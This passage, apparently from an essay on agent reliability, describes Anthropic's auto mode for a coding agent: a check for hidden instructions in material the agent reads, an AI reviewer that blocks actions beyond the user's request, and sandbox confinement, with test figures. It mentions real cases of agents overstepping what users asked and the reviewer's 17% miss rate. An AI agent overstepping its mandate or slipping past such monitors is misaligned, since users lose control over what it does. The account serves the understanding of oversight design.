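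Auto mode replaces most of the requests with automated checks. One looks for hidden instructions in the material that the agent reads. Another uses a second AI model to review the agent's actions and block those that go beyond what the user asked for. Anthropic tested this reviewer on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and it missed 17% of them, or about nine. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic doesn't recommend it as a replacement for careful human review where mistakes would have serious consequences.

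Anthropic had earlier taken a step in the same direction by confining the agent to a limited set of files and network connections, as described in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025). In Anthropic's internal use, this cut permission requests by 84%. Confinement limits the damage errors can do but doesn't make them rarer, so it is an alternative to spending on reliability as the economic models define it.

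In this case, Anthropic spent more on safeguards when it took the person out of individual decisions. Liability doesn't explain the change, because the law on who pays for an agent's mistakes stayed the same. Users wanted fewer interruptions, and some were already using a setting that skipped every approval request without any check. The automated reviewer was an improvement for those users, even though it misses some errors. It might be worse for users who had read each request carefully, but Anthropic didn't test people on the same 52 cases.
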